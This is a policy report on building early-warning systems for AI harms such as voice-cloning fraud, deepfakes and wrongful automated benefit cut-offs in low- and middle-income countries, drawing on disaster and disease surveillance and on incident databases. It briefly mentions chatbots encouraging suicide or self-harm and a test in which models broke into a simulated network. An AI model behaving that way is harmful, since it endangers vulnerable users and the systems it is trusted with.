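# Early-warning systems for AI threats in low- and middle-income countries

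## What an early-warning system is

An early-warning system is a standing arrangement that detects signs of a coming or growing harm, assesses them, and alerts people who can act before most of the damage is done. Governments have run such systems for decades for cyclones, floods, famine and epidemics. The idea of using them for harms from artificial intelligence, such as fraud with cloned voices or faulty automated decisions, is much newer and has little track record, so most of what anyone knows about warning people in poor countries comes from systems for weather and disease.

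### The four parts

Disaster agencies share a definition of an early-warning system that the UN General Assembly adopted. *Early warning system* (2017), an entry in the glossary of the UN Office for Disaster Risk Reduction (UNDRR), lists four elements. The first is knowledge of the risk, which requires data on the dangers a place faces and the people they would hit. The second is detecting and forecasting the danger. The third is a warning, sent by an official source, that is timely, accurate and specific enough to act on. The fourth is that the people who receive the warning are ready to respond. According to the entry, failure in one element, or poor coordination between them, could cause the whole system to fail.

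*From Japan to Rwanda, Early Warnings Are Saving Lives*, published by allAfrica, describes a case from Rwanda in which all four parts worked. A tea farmer in Karongi district learned from a women's cooperative, text messages, local radio and loudspeakers that heavy rain would come within 48 hours. She reinforced her terraces, cleared the water channels and stored her dried leaves. The forecast gave her time to prepare, and she heard it through channels such as the cooperative and the loudspeakers. Someone also had to understand what heavy rain does to a terraced hillside to think of warning tea farmers. A farmer who didn't know what to do, or had no time to do it, would have lost the tea despite the warning.

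Detection is the part of an early-warning system that a country can most easily borrow, though evacuation has to happen where the people are. When a magnitude 8.8 earthquake struck off Kamchatka in July 2025, the Pacific Tsunami Warning Center sent its first messages within ten minutes, and Ecuador moved more than 2,300 people out of danger in the Galápagos hours before the waves arrived. Detection can also be cheap. *Disaster warning systems race to keep pace with galloping climate risks* (Jessop, Aquino and Sharma, 2026) describes a woman in an eastern suburb of Lima who climbs to her roof twice a day in the rainy season to measure the rainfall.

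Good forecasts do not guarantee a response. UNDRR's *Global Status of Multi-Hazard Early Warning Systems 2025* (2025) reports that forecasters on the Arabian Peninsula could warn of severe dust storms, but the public underestimated the danger and the authorities had to run awareness campaigns. In Barbados, in August 2024, the weather service raised a thunderstorm watch to a warning just as a large concert was due to start, and the authorities emptied the venue. Lightning struck within five kilometres, and a small shift in the storm's path could have brought it onto the site. Some of the crowd may well have thought the warning was a false alarm. Successful warnings often have no visible result, which makes them hard to defend when budgets are set.

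### Which countries, and what they have built so far

The World Bank sorts countries by gross national income per person, a rough measure of average yearly income. Low- and middle-income countries are those below its high-income line, which was $13,935 in the July 2025 list. They contain most of the world's people and have very little in common. Malawi is low-income, Nepal and India are lower-middle-income, and Brazil is upper-middle-income. Even within the lower-middle-income group, India's economy is more than eighty times the size of Nepal's.

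That difference determines what a government can attempt. To guard against floods from bursting glacial lakes, India has listed 195 high-risk lakes, sent expeditions to 45 of them and installed solar-powered weather stations above 5,000 metres. Nepal shares the same mountains but has a far smaller budget. Similarly, Malawi may be unable to afford an early-warning system for AI threats that India or Brazil could fund from one ministry's budget, unless it shares the cost with neighbours or builds on something it already has.

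Many low- and middle-income countries already have some capacity to warn people of dangerous weather and other disasters. Since 2022 the UN has run Early Warnings for All, a programme that aims to protect everyone on Earth with such warnings by the end of 2027. The World Meteorological Organization (WMO), the UN's weather agency, and the UN Office for Disaster Risk Reduction (UNDRR) track progress in a yearly report, *Global Status of Multi-Hazard Early Warning Systems*. "Multi-hazard" means that one system covers several dangers. The latest edition, published on 11 November 2026, lists 136 countries with some capacity of this kind, which is 70 per cent of all countries and 17 more than in March 2025, according to Europa Press' *El 70% de los países tiene sistemas de alerta temprana*. The number was 55 in 2015, according to UNDRR's *Sendai Framework Monitor data and analytics*. Africa added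 11 countries in the past year and stands at 77 per cent.

Coverage figures, which governments report themselves, make early-warning systems look better than they are. In UNDRR's data from April 2026, 128 countries reported having a system, but 62 rated their own as only limited to moderate. A separate WMO assessment of 62 countries found that half had only basic capacity and 16 per cent had less than that (*UN weather agency urges action to close gaps in disaster warning systems*, L'Orient Today, October 2025).

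As of October 2025, 26 of the 44 least developed countries (the UN's list of the poorest and most vulnerable states) reported having an early-warning system, as did 17 of 37 small island developing states. The least developed countries also scored lowest for the completeness of their systems, at 0.44 out of 1 against a world average of 0.54. Some of the shortfall is in detection. UN Secretary-General António Guterres has pointed out that some European countries have more weather stations meeting global standards than all of Africa. Some is in communication, as only 38 countries had a fully working cell-broadcast service, which sends a warning to every phone in an area, by June 2026.

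Countries with substantial or comprehensive early-warning systems have disaster death rates 6.1 times lower than countries with limited or moderate ones. This correlation may overstate the effect of warnings, because a country that can afford a full warning system can usually also afford sturdier houses and better hospitals. Evidence from single systems is more direct. In Iraq, UNDRR credits a new dust-storm warning service with contributing to a 20 per cent drop in emergency visits for breathing problems during storms. Some plans also now use warnings to release money before a disaster hits. In 2025, 54 countries used such plans 146 times, reaching 9.6 million people with about $120 million arranged in advance, or roughly $12 per person.

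### AI incidents and AI hazards

An early-warning system for AI threats first needs a definition of what counts as a case. The most widely used one comes from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries. *Defining AI incidents and related terms* (Perset and Aranda, 2024) defines an AI incident as an event, or a series of events, in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system directly or indirectly harms people's health, the running of critical infrastructure, human rights or other legally protected rights, property, communities or the environment. An AI hazard is an event that could plausibly lead to an incident but has not done so.

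Anyone sorting reports needs the clarifications as well as the definitions. Deliberate misuse counts, so fraud using a cloned voice is an AI incident even if the software worked correctly. Financial loss comes under property, psychological harm under health, and disinformation under rights. Many small incidents can add up to a serious one. Near misses are hazards, a term that can confuse newcomers from disaster work, where it means the cyclone or flood itself.

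Perset and Aranda also define an AI disaster as a serious incident that disrupts a community or society and may exceed its capacity to cope with its own resources. They took this from the disaster definitions of UNDRR and the Red Cross. Because countries differ in their capacity to cope, the same event could be a disaster in Malawi but not in Brazil. Under the definitions, each country judges how serious an incident is. This is useful for low- and middle-income countries, which seem to have had little input into the paper. Mexico was the only middle-income country among the eight whose national delegates it thanks by name.

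Others define these terms differently. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) counts near misses as incidents and notes that no consensus definition had emerged by July 2025. Two countries using different definitions could report quite different totals for the same events. The OECD's terms are the safer choice for a country starting from nothing, mainly because the largest public monitor already uses them.

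### Event-based and indicator-based surveillance

Satellite pictures show a cyclone days before it hurts anyone. An epidemic usually shows up through its first patients, and the earliest sign of harm from AI is often a handful of victims too. Disease control, which has two ways of watching for outbreaks, therefore offers closer models than meteorology does.

Event-based surveillance collects unstructured reports of anything unusual and checks them quickly. Suppose a shopkeeper rings a health hotline to say that several children in one village have a fever and a rash. The World Health Organization's guide *Early Warning Alert and Response in Emergencies* (2022) calls this unverified report a *signal*. A health worker goes to the village to check it. If the report is true, it becomes an *event*. If the health team then judges the risk high enough to require an investigation, a response or a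 public message, it becomes an *alert*. *Evaluation of a multi-component early warning system for pastoralist populations* describes how Médecins Sans Frontières, a medical charity, uses the same steps among herding communities in Ethiopia's Doolo zone. The method needs little more than a telephone and someone to go and check the reports.

The OECD's monitor is the nearest AI equivalent. According to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, a commercial news service processes more than 150,000 articles a day and groups them by event. The monitor takes in only events that the service has tagged as AI-related, and language models label each one as an incident, a hazard or unrelated. The pipeline runs daily on events from one to four days earlier. Its yield is uncertain because the OECD's page gives an average of around 10 incidents and hazards a day in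 one place and 30 in another. The OECD does not independently verify what the articles report, so in WHO's terms the monitor produces signals, which someone else has to verify.

Indicator-based surveillance counts defined cases from fixed sources at regular intervals. For example, clinics in a district might use the same case definition to count patients with acute watery diarrhoea, the main sign of cholera, and report the number every week. The health ministry compares the count with the usual level, and someone must investigate when it reaches a preset alert threshold.

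The closest AI example is OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media*, which sorts the monitor's reports into 14 themes, such as child safety and cyberattacks, and tracks each theme's share of the coverage over time. But this measures newspaper coverage, which declines even when a harm continues. A true counterpart to the clinic reports would require every bank to tell the central bank each month how many cloned-voice frauds its customers had suffered, using one agreed definition.

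Bank returns would miss any type of fraud that nobody had defined, while a hotline or news scan would catch new types but miss common ones that were no longer news. WHO's *Early detection, assessment and response to acute public health events* says governments need both kinds of monitoring to meet their duties under the International Health Regulations, the treaty on cross-border health threats. The argument applies to AI with little change.

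### What it is often confused with

The system most often confused with an early-warning system is a database of past incidents, which looks similar and supplies some of the same data. The OECD built its incident monitor to give policy discussions an evidence base, and nobody is on duty to alert a bank or a ministry when an entry appears. Its coverage is also incomplete, as OECD's *AI Incidents* acknowledges that press reports are likely to cover only a small subset of incidents. Every warning system needs such a database to understand the risk, just as a flood warning system needs records of past floods, but the database does not issue warnings.

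Laboratory tests show what a model can do under conditions the tester chose. They can give early notice of a danger, but they don't show what happens once millions of people have the model, including criminals and many people writing in languages that nobody tested. *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), from the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN's telecoms agency, similarly argues that checks before release are often insufficient, because a dangerous model may be released anyway and a released model may become dangerous later.

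Long-range forecasts are useful for planning. In November 2026, WMO's seasonal outlook indicated that the current El Niño, a periodic warming of the Pacific that disturbs weather worldwide, could reach unprecedented strength. A finance minister can use that outlook to set money aside, but the tea farmer in Karongi could not have learned from it that she needed to clear her channels by Thursday. Predictions of what AI will be able to do in three years can likewise help people decide what to prepare for, but they don't show what is happening this week or to whom.

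The most dangerous confusion is between early warning and police surveillance, because people will stop ringing a hotline if they think the police are listening. The word "surveillance" is used for both. Police and intelligence services watch people they suspect, usually in secret, and pass what they learn to investigators, whereas an early-warning system monitors patterns of harm and warns the people at risk. It can usually do this without names, since a count of frauds by district is enough to warn the district. The distinction is not absolute, because disease teams do keep lists of individual patients during an outbreak.

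### No country is known to have one for AI

As of December 2026, no country, rich or poor, is publicly known to run a full early-warning system for AI threats, with all four parts in place. The ITU's 2025 report described governments and standards bodies as still exploring how to monitor AI systems after release. Some pieces do exist. The OECD's monitor does some detection. AI safety institutes, which are public bodies that test advanced models and study their risks, help with knowing the risk. The ITU lists Kenya among the countries that have one, alongside much richer countries such as Japan and the United Kingdom. An African early-warning system for AI is still only a proposal. Some intelligence service may be tracking AI threats in secret, but it lacks the communication part if its warnings never reach the banks, hospitals and people at risk.

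## Which AI threats to watch for, and why locally

An emerging AI threat is a type of harm that AI causes or could plausibly cause to people in a country, and that is new or growing there. Cloned-voice fraud is one example. A pensioner sending money to a fraudster who uses a cloned voice is an incident in the OECD's sense, and such incidents are evidence that the threat has reached the country. A threat can be new to one country and familiar in another, so a fraud that banks in London know well can still catch banks in Lilongwe unprepared.

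AI also has to make a real difference to the harm, by making it more common, larger or harder to stop. Letter scams would meet this test if chatbots let swindlers send ten thousand begging letters in fluent Chichewa where they used to send a few hundred clumsy ones, but not if a swindler merely used a chatbot to draft a letter he would otherwise have written by hand.

### Four hard cases

Suppose a voice recording spreads on WhatsApp two days before an election, in which a candidate seems to promise to drive out an ethnic group. Nobody can prove before the vote that software made it. The definition requires only that AI could plausibly cause the harm, so cloned voices of candidates count as a threat from the first credible case, and warnings can go out before people vote.

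*Toward an African Agenda for AI Safety* (Segun, Adams and colleagues, 2025), a white paper by researchers and practitioners from Africa, says that AI-altered audio clips and social media bots spread false stories during Kenya's 2022 election and worsened ethnic tensions. The evidence for AI's role may be weak, because the BBC article it cites is, going by its title, about misinformation over academic qualifications. A bigger difficulty is that a government could call a genuine recording fake in order to suppress it. The paper also says that the Nigerian government sought access to Twitter's systems in 2022 so that it could delete posts it considered anti-government. A government with that record shouldn't be the only judge of which recordings are real.

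Call-centre layoffs are harder to classify, because no system has malfunctioned and nobody has broken a law. Kenya's outsourcing association counts almost two million digital workers in the country, and outsourcing adds about $200 million to Ghana's economy. The African telecoms company MTN uses a chatbot, Zigi, to answer customer queries, and Segun and colleagues write that it has affected the number of call-centre staff, though they give no figure. One company's layoffs probably fall outside the OECD's list of harms, but the list includes harm to communities, so it would cover the loss of most of a city's call-centre jobs. Mass displacement is a slowly emerging threat, and regular headcounts from the big employers would show it better than a hotline.

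In the Indian state of Telangana, software called Samagra Vedika links people's records across government databases to find those too well off for subsidised food. Al Jazeera reported in January 2024 that the state had cancelled more than 1.8 million food cards between 2014 and 2019 without notice. In one case the software mistook a widow's late husband, a rickshaw puller, for a car owner with a similar name. The Supreme Court ordered a recheck. By July 2022 officials had reviewed 205,734 applications and found 15,471 of the applicants (about 7.5 per cent) eligible.

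Wrongful benefit cut-offs by automated systems belong on the list, whether or not record-matching software counts as AI. Either way, the family goes hungry and the remedy is to have a person check before the card stops working. These cut-offs are hard to detect because each one looks like a clerical error to the person affected, and the office that could spot the pattern is usually the one that bought the software.

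The last case is a cyberattack that a gang abroad launches with AI's help. INTERPOL's *African Cyberthreat Assessment Report 2026* (2026) describes a suspected attack on Uganda's electricity transmission company in August 2025 using ransomware, which locks a victim's files so that criminals can demand payment. The attack compromised the systems that monitor the national grid. Whether the attackers used AI is not publicly known, and the engineers in Kampala would have seen the same locked screens either way. An attack from abroad counts as local because it does harm locally, but it only becomes an AI threat if there is some sign of AI in it, such as attacks that suddenly get faster or phishing messages that suddenly improve in a language where they used to be bad. Otherwise the national computer security incident response team can treat it as ordinary cybercrime. PromptLock, ransomware that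 uses a generative model to write its own code, is so far an academic concept by INTERPOL's account, which makes it a hazard worth knowing about but no reason to raise an alarm.

### The argument for a local system

The case for building a warning system in, say, Zambia, when there are already monitors in Paris and Washington, rests on four premises:

1. AI threats reach countries that neither build AI nor use much of it.
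2. Those threats take local forms.
3. Monitors abroad miss or misread the local forms.
4. A local warning would let someone act usefully in time.

The case for a local early-warning system in Zambia depends on four conditions. AI threats must reach countries that use little AI, or Zambia would have nothing to watch for. The threats must look different in Zambia, and foreign monitors must not see the Zambian versions clearly, or Zambia could rely on other people's warnings for free. Someone in Zambia must also be able to act on a warning, or it would only spread worry.

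### Threats reach countries that use little AI

Africa has less than 1 per cent of the world's supercomputers and about 2 per cent of its data centres, according to Segun and colleagues. But it had more than 1.1 billion mobile subscriptions in 2025, about 570 million internet users and more than $1.1 trillion in digital transactions, according to INTERPOL. A fraudster who uses AI to clone a voice can target anyone with a phone and a mobile wallet, even in places with little computing infrastructure.

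In Uganda, a deepfake video of a prominent public figure promoted a fake investment scheme, and people lost more than $2 million before the authorities stepped in. In Ghana, fraudsters use deepfakes to pose as relatives and ask for mobile money. OpenAI banned ChatGPT accounts that a self-described youth organisation had used to write comments around Ghana's presidential election. Some threats come from groups not usually thought of as technology users. Former members of Boko Haram, the armed group in north-east Nigeria, told Antonia Juelich of Cambridge University that some fighters had used commercial AI models in their operations. Juelich's July 2026 study is based on 57 interviews with 27 people. Premium Times' *Boko Haram used ChatGPT, other AI tools to plan attacks, build bombs* notes that the study has no forensic evidence and cannot show that AI made the group more capable.

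Jobs can disappear in the same way. If a company in a rich country replaces its outsourced call centre in Nairobi with a chatbot, workers there lose their jobs even though nobody in Kenya adopted the AI.

### What INTERPOL's 55 per cent and $484 million measure

People will most often quote INTERPOL's figures for AI crime in Africa, but neither of the two figures here measures what it seems to. INTERPOL links AI to 55 per cent of reported cybercrime and puts losses from cybercrime at $484 million in 2025, up from $192 million the year before.

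The 55 per cent comes from an INTERPOL survey of 49 African member countries, of which 36 responded. The response rate was 94 per cent in West Africa but only 56 per cent in East Africa. INTERPOL asked how often countries had observed cybercrime cases that used AI, and offered the answers frequently, occasionally, rarely, never and not sure. It then added the 47 per cent who answered "occasionally" to the 8 per cent who answered "frequently". Those shares fit 17 and 3 of the 36 countries, so the finding is almost certainly that officials in about 20 countries see AI in cybercrime at least occasionally. A country where AI appeared in one case out of fifty could truthfully have answered "occasionally".

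INTERPOL's report nevertheless gives the 55 per cent figure as the share of *cases* that involved AI "in some capacity". The press release goes further, describing AI as "enabling 55 per cent of reported cybercrimes" (INTERPOL, 2026). "Linked to AI" means that officials believed they had seen AI in some of their cases, in any role from a deepfake to a better-written email. They may well be wrong in either direction, because only 22 per cent of digital forensic units in the survey had a working knowledge of AI-driven threats. A unit without that knowledge could easily miss a cloned voice or blame AI for an ordinary scam.

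The $484 million covers only the losses that police tied to one operation, Serengeti 2.0, which ran from June to August 2025 in 18 African countries and the United Kingdom. INTERPOL's footnote for the figure cites Microsoft's *New cyberthreats such as AI-enhanced phishing can boost the profitability of attacks* (2025), which credits the World Economic Forum. The World Economic Forum's *Cybercrime Atlas Impact Report 2025* (2025) in turn cites INTERPOL. The $192 million for 2024 comes from the previous operation, which lasted two months, and INTERPOL's *Major cybercrime operation nets 1,006 suspects* (2024) describes those losses as worldwide.

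The two numbers come from two police operations, so the increase between them is weak evidence about cybercrime in general. Most of the 2025 total comes from one case. INTERPOL's *African authorities dismantle massive cybercrime and fraud networks, recover millions* (2025) describes an online investment fraud in Zambia in which 65,000 people lost an estimated $300 million after seeing advertisements for high returns on cryptocurrency. Without that case, the 2025 total is about $185 million, slightly less than the 2024 total. The press release does not mention AI.

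INTERPOL also quotes an estimate of at least $5 billion in direct damage from cybercrime across Africa in 2025, ten times the other total, and warns that national data are inconsistent. Nobody has a good figure for the AI share of either total. INTERPOL's assessments for other regions deserve the same scrutiny before a ministry bases a budget on them, including the one for Asia and the South Pacific, which uses information from 18 countries.

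Officials in more than half of the countries that responded to the survey say they have encountered AI in crime, even though the continent has very little AI industry of its own. That is decent evidence that AI threats reach countries without much AI industry, but we can't infer much from it about how large those threats are.

### Threats take local forms

Mobile-money fraud was the most widespread scam in INTERPOL's survey, reported by 97 per cent of responding countries. Much of it works by SIM swap, in which a criminal persuades the phone company to move the victim's number to a new SIM card, receives the victim's security codes and empties the wallet. In Kenya, criminals obtained more than 123,000 fraudulent SIM cards in 2025 and took an estimated $3.8 million. A SIM swap doesn't require AI, but criminals can now use AI to get through identity checks. They can combine a real person's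 data with AI-made details to create a customer who doesn't exist, then register SIM cards and take out mobile loans in that name.

These frauds fell in Nigeria after it tied SIM cards to its national identity database. INTERPOL reports that the hotspots then shifted to Cameroon, Mali and Tanzania, where identity checks were weaker, particularly in rural areas and informal finance. A warning from Lagos would have been much more useful in Yaoundé than one from New York about fake customers opening credit cards.

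The lures are local too. In French-speaking West and Central Africa, operators of unlicensed loan apps collect personal data from borrowers, then harass them with automated calls and threats of public exposure. Côte d'Ivoire shut down two such services. Elsewhere, scammers have used deepfakes of national leaders to advertise fake AI trading platforms. Microsoft says attackers now use AI to write phishing messages in local languages and try out many advanced tactics in Africa first. Microsoft sells security products, so it has some interest in making these claims, but the one about language is easy to believe.

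Harm from AI mistakes can be just as local. Segun and colleagues report that Meta's automated moderation in the Middle East and North Africa wrongly flagged posts 77 per cent of the time in 2020, while in Ethiopia it failed to catch hate speech during the Tigray war. The company's global averages would have revealed neither problem.

In 2019 the facial-recognition system in Buenos Aires picked out Guillermo Ibarrola at a train station, and police held him for six days over a robbery in another city. The system had recognised the right face, WIRED reported in 2023, but the wanted list contained Ibarrola's identity number instead of a namesake's. A laboratory test of the software would have missed the error because it was in an Argentine database. A judge suspended the system in 2022, but counting mistaken stops from the first month could have revealed the problem years earlier.

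These examples make the premise about local forms the best supported of the four, but it does not hold for every threat. A flaw in widely used software is the same in Lusaka as in Lyon, so for that kind of threat a country should just use the warnings that others publish.

### Outside monitors and useful action

Incident databases built abroad hold few African cases, and those can be misleading. The OECD's *AI Drives 55% of Cybercrime Across Africa* (2026), an automatic entry in its incident monitor, combined INTERPOL's two numbers and attributed the whole $484 million to criminals' use of AI. An analyst in Lusaka who remembered the Zambian investment fraud would have caught the mistake, but this is only one example, and a careful reader in Paris could have caught it too.

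Whether people act on warnings is a separate and harder matter, but countries often have the means to act even when they don't control the AI model. Malawi cannot make an American company change its model, but it can tell mobile operators to check identities again before replacing a SIM card, or have radio stations warn listeners about a particular scam. Tanzania enforced SIM registration more strictly and reported 19 per cent fewer fraud attempts. When fraudsters tried to divert $7.9 million from a petroleum company, authorities in Senegal froze the destination account in time.

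INTERPOL reports that banks that spot suspicious transactions often cannot block a SIM swap or freeze an account without a court order, which can take weeks or months. In a country with this restriction, a warning about such fraud would not help until the law changed, and the money for a warning system might be better spent on legal reform.

### An African proposal

Segun and colleagues come closest to a published design. One of their five recommendations is a continent-wide system of early warning and monitoring for "AI-driven large-scale threats". They aim it at two linked problems, AI-faked content and the use of AI to manipulate public opinion on a large scale.

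The system would monitor social media, messaging services and radio in real time for deepfakes and coordinated disinformation. Segun and colleagues suggest using multilingual language models to flag inflammatory stories spreading in languages that few people track, such as Kiswahili and Oromo, and image-recognition software to spot deepfake pictures and videos before they go viral. People with local knowledge would work alongside the software, though the paper does not explain how. Journalists, community peacebuilders, local communities and the authorities would receive the warnings and could respond before rumours led to violence.

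The system would also need benchmarks, or standard tests of how well a model performs, in at least 25 African languages. Operators could use these to check whether a detector that works in English also works in Oromo, and whether it treats different groups fairly. Local languages would matter at every stage, including data collection, risk assessment and warnings. Segun and colleagues also expect the work to produce open datasets and AI models for African languages.

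The benchmarks are the best part of the proposal. The same paper describes how badly Meta's moderation worked in Arabic and in Ethiopia, and a new detector built for Oromo on a smaller budget could easily do worse. A benchmark would at least show this before anyone relied on the detector. It would need constant updates, since people invent new slang and insults, particularly during a conflict.

The paper doesn't specify who would host the system, although it separately proposes an African AI Safety Institute. It gives no budget, and it doesn't specify how strong a signal must be before someone issues an alert or who checks the signal first. It also sets no limits on what a government could do with a tool that scans messages for inflammatory stories. This omission is surprising because the paper's chapter on risks describes activists' fears about facial-recognition cameras in Zimbabwe and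 Uganda. A system that flags "incendiary narratives" for the authorities would also be well suited to finding a government's critics. The paper treats private messages, public posts and radio together, although monitoring private messages raises problems that monitoring the other two does not.

The warning system also leaves out voice-cloning fraud, cyberattacks, lost call-centre jobs and biased credit scoring, though Segun and colleagues discuss them all at length. Of the four hard cases above, it would catch only the faked recording. Disinformation is a reasonable place to start because it can lead to deaths where ethnic tension is high. But it is also the threat where warnings are most open to political abuse and success is hardest to measure. Fraud would be an easier first target because victims know how much they lost, banks and mobile operators already keep records, and few governments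 have a reason to censor news of a scam.

### Three objections

Low AI use reduces the risk of AI malfunctions, but not necessarily of criminal misuse. A hospital without diagnostic software cannot suffer from its mistakes, and a ministry that processes welfare claims by hand will not cut anyone off by algorithm. Criminal misuse, however, depends on how many people can be reached by phone and have money in a digital wallet, and those numbers are high in many countries that use little AI. A low-use country should therefore start by watching for fraud, fakes and lost outsourcing contracts, and add the malfunctions of a particular system when a ministry buys it.

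The objection that the money would do more good in clinics or schools is serious for the poorest countries. Ghanaians lost $1.3 million to mobile-money fraud in the first quarter of 2025, or about $5 million a year at that rate. If AI played a part in all of that fraud, a small warning team costing $200,000 a year would pay for itself by preventing 4 per cent of the losses. If AI played a part in only a tenth of it, the team would have to prevent nearly 40 per cent of the AI-related losses, which is not plausible.

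Reported losses understate the harm, since many victims never come forward and the total leaves out election violence and families without food. Even so, a separate AI office would be hard to justify on fraud alone in a country of Ghana's size, and harder in Malawi. It would make more sense to have an existing fraud desk or incident response team also record when AI seems to be involved, which costs a fraction as much and takes little money from clinics. A country without such a desk should probably build one for fraud in general first.

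**Countries should adopt AI first and worry about its dangers later.** The World Bank's *World Development Report 2026* stresses adoption, and poor countries have a lot to gain from cheap translation, tutoring and medical advice. The evidence above doesn't justify keeping useful AI out of a poor country, because the documented losses are too small and too few of them come from AI that the country itself adopted.

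A warning system does not require anyone to delay adopting AI. A company can launch a farming chatbot in Zambia without asking its permission. Segun and colleagues argue for addressing safety alongside adoption. Telangana eagerly adopted its software without doing so, and families lost their food for years before a court made officials check. If someone had counted the successful appeals from the first month, the state could have kept the software and fixed the matching.

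The two goals compete for people. A country with thirty AI specialists may not want five of them watching for threats. But most of the early work is answering phones, checking stories and comparing this month's fraud reports with last month's, which a good fraud investigator can do with a few weeks' training.

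## Where reports of AI harm come from

Two public databases, the AI Incident Database and the OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor, provide reports of AI harm for free. The Responsible AI Collaborative, an American non-profit, maintains the first. Both depend mostly on journalists, so they rarely include events that no news outlet covers. Police hotlines, phone companies and charities often hear from victims first, but a country has to ask them for their reports.

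### How the AI Incident Database works

Readers submit articles about AI systems harming people to the AI Incident Database through a web form, giving each article's address, title, author and dates. An editor then checks whether the database already covers the event. If it does, the editor adds the article to the existing record as a further report. If not, the editor creates a numbered incident with a title, a date, a description of about 500 characters, and fields for who built the system, who used it and whom it harmed.

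The *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) sets out five questions that editors apply to reports. They ask whether there was a specific event, whether anyone can identify an AI system in it, whether the system helped to cause the harm, whether there was real harm or a credible near miss, and whether at least one source supports the account. To judge causation, the editor asks whether the harm would probably have happened in much the same way without AI. A chatbot's wrong answer that nobody relied on does not qualify, but a voice-cloning scam that a bank clerk stops just before the victim pays qualifies as a near harm.

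These rules keep the records tidy but leave out some evidence that would be useful for early warning. The database classifies studies that report a pattern without identifiable cases as "issues", not incidents. A central bank's monthly total of losses to voice-cloning scams would therefore not count as an incident, though a single pensioner's loss would. The database also records public allegations without determining whether they are true.

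The AI Incident Database held just over 750 incidents in 2024, according to *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (2024). By November 2026 its newest record was number 1812. There seem to be slightly fewer records than that number implies, so the total is probably about 1,800.

A fairly small group of people finds most of these cases. In *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) counted 5,866 submissions as of about May 2026, of which 4,932 came from 123 named contributors. Most of these contributors send in what they happen to read, though some set keyword alerts or search foreign news with machine translation.

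Atherton (2026), in *AI Incident Roundup*, describes noticing faked videos around Kosovo's election and then searching the local press for earlier cases. At least 15 of the 148 incidents added between May and July 2026 came from Kosovo, which has fewer than two million people. Atherton warns against treating such clusters as a measure of how often harm occurs. Other small countries may have few reported incidents only because nobody has yet done a similar search for them. A graduate in Lusaka with a few free weeks could do one for Zambia at almost no cost.

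### How the OECD monitor works

The OECD's monitor uses software instead of volunteers. The news service described earlier sends it about 1,000 AI-related events a day. A small language model removes the ones that look irrelevant, and a larger model labels the rest. The software then labels each article separately, and the event takes whichever label most of its articles received. An event first labeled an incident becomes a hazard if two of its three articles describe only a possible harm.

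Another model writes the title and summary and fills in the country, the type of harm, its severity and the people affected. It uses three articles that the software picks from the highest-ranked outlets in their own countries. The software then compares the new entry with the ten most similar existing ones and merges it with any that cover the same event. It keeps adding articles for four days, after which, the OECD warns, a late article is likely to become a separate entry.

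OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* is much larger than the volunteers' database and much less reliable. It listed about 19,533 incidents and hazards at the start of December 2026. Mengesha and colleagues had counted 14,530 around May (9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards), so it has grown by roughly 25 entries a day.

The entries for 1 December 2026 show some of the problems. One entry, labelled an incident, combines real breaches of Canadian government networks with a British laboratory test in which OpenAI's models broke into a simulated company network. The Canadian breaches also have their own entry. The hazards listed that day include a prediction that advanced AI will make asset prices collapse and a plan to put a data centre into orbit.

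Mengesha and colleagues searched the monitor for American cases of chatbots encouraging suicide or self-harm. They found 77 matching entries for 2025, but only three individual cases remained after they removed duplicates and general articles about the problem. For 2024, eight matches fell to one. Counts for other topics may fall less, because suicide cases attract unusually heavy coverage, but the monitor's raw totals are still unsuitable for a budget request. Even a cleaned count would need correcting for how many people use AI.

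An analyst can still make good use of the database by filtering it for one country each morning and reading the articles behind the entries. This takes a few minutes and gives a small team leads to check by telephone.

### Why so few reports come from Africa

African countries accounted for about 1.3 per cent of the incidents in the OECD's monitor and about 4.2 per cent of those in the AI Incident Database between February 2020 and July 2026, according to *Strengthening AI Incident Monitoring and Reporting in Africa for Global AI Safety* (Iradukunda, 2026). Africa has more than 1.5 billion people, nearly a fifth of the world's population. The 4.2 per cent amounts to about 70 records for 54 countries.

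Lower use of AI must explain part of the gap, but probably not most of it, since officials in about 20 African countries told INTERPOL that they had seen AI used in cybercrime. Iradukunda attributes the gap to the databases recording only harms that have already become public. The African share may be higher in the AI Incident Database because its editors scan African news and fact-checking sites.

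Mengesha and colleagues describe six filters that a harm must pass through before it appears in a database. Someone has to detect the harm, recognise AI's part in it and make a record. The record must reach a person willing to report it, the database must pick up that report, and the case must fit the database's definition. If half the cases reaching each filter got through, fewer than 2 per cent of all cases would enter the database.

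Mengesha and colleagues use a credit-scoring model that marks down everyone from certain districts as an example of a harm that is likely to go unrecognized. Each applicant sees only their own refusal, and none can afford to sue. The lender has no reason to publish its records, and it eventually replaces the model before anyone has identified the pattern.

Searching only in English also misses cases. In *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms*, Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025) wanted to include regions that such work usually neglects, such as the Middle East and Africa, but all 1.2 million online articles they started with were in English. Restricting the sample to rated national news outlets cut it to 163,314, and paywalls and dead links left only 42,853 they could read, from 27 countries. A scam that spread by Oromo-language radio could have entered the sample only if an English-language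 article covered it.

Weak detection also determines which cases are recorded. Most African incidents in the databases are deepfakes, scams and fraud, which Iradukunda attributes to their being easier to discover than harms that are diffuse or hidden inside institutions. Faked videos of Ghana's president, John Mahama, asking people for money and personal data are easier to discover than a clerk's software wrongly refusing someone a benefit, because the videos show a famous person whose spokesman can deny them.

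The same imbalance appears worldwide. Of the 148 incidents in Atherton's roundup, 27 were scams and 25 were political influence operations. Only 8 were about policing, surveillance and other public-sector decisions, and 5 were about jobs, pricing and profiling. Deepfakes may be the main AI threat, as a minister reading only these databases would conclude, but the databases would look much the same if they were not.

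### Sources inside the country

Organisations that already take complaints can fill many of these gaps. Few of them ask about AI, so the main task is to get them to add a question about it and share the answers.

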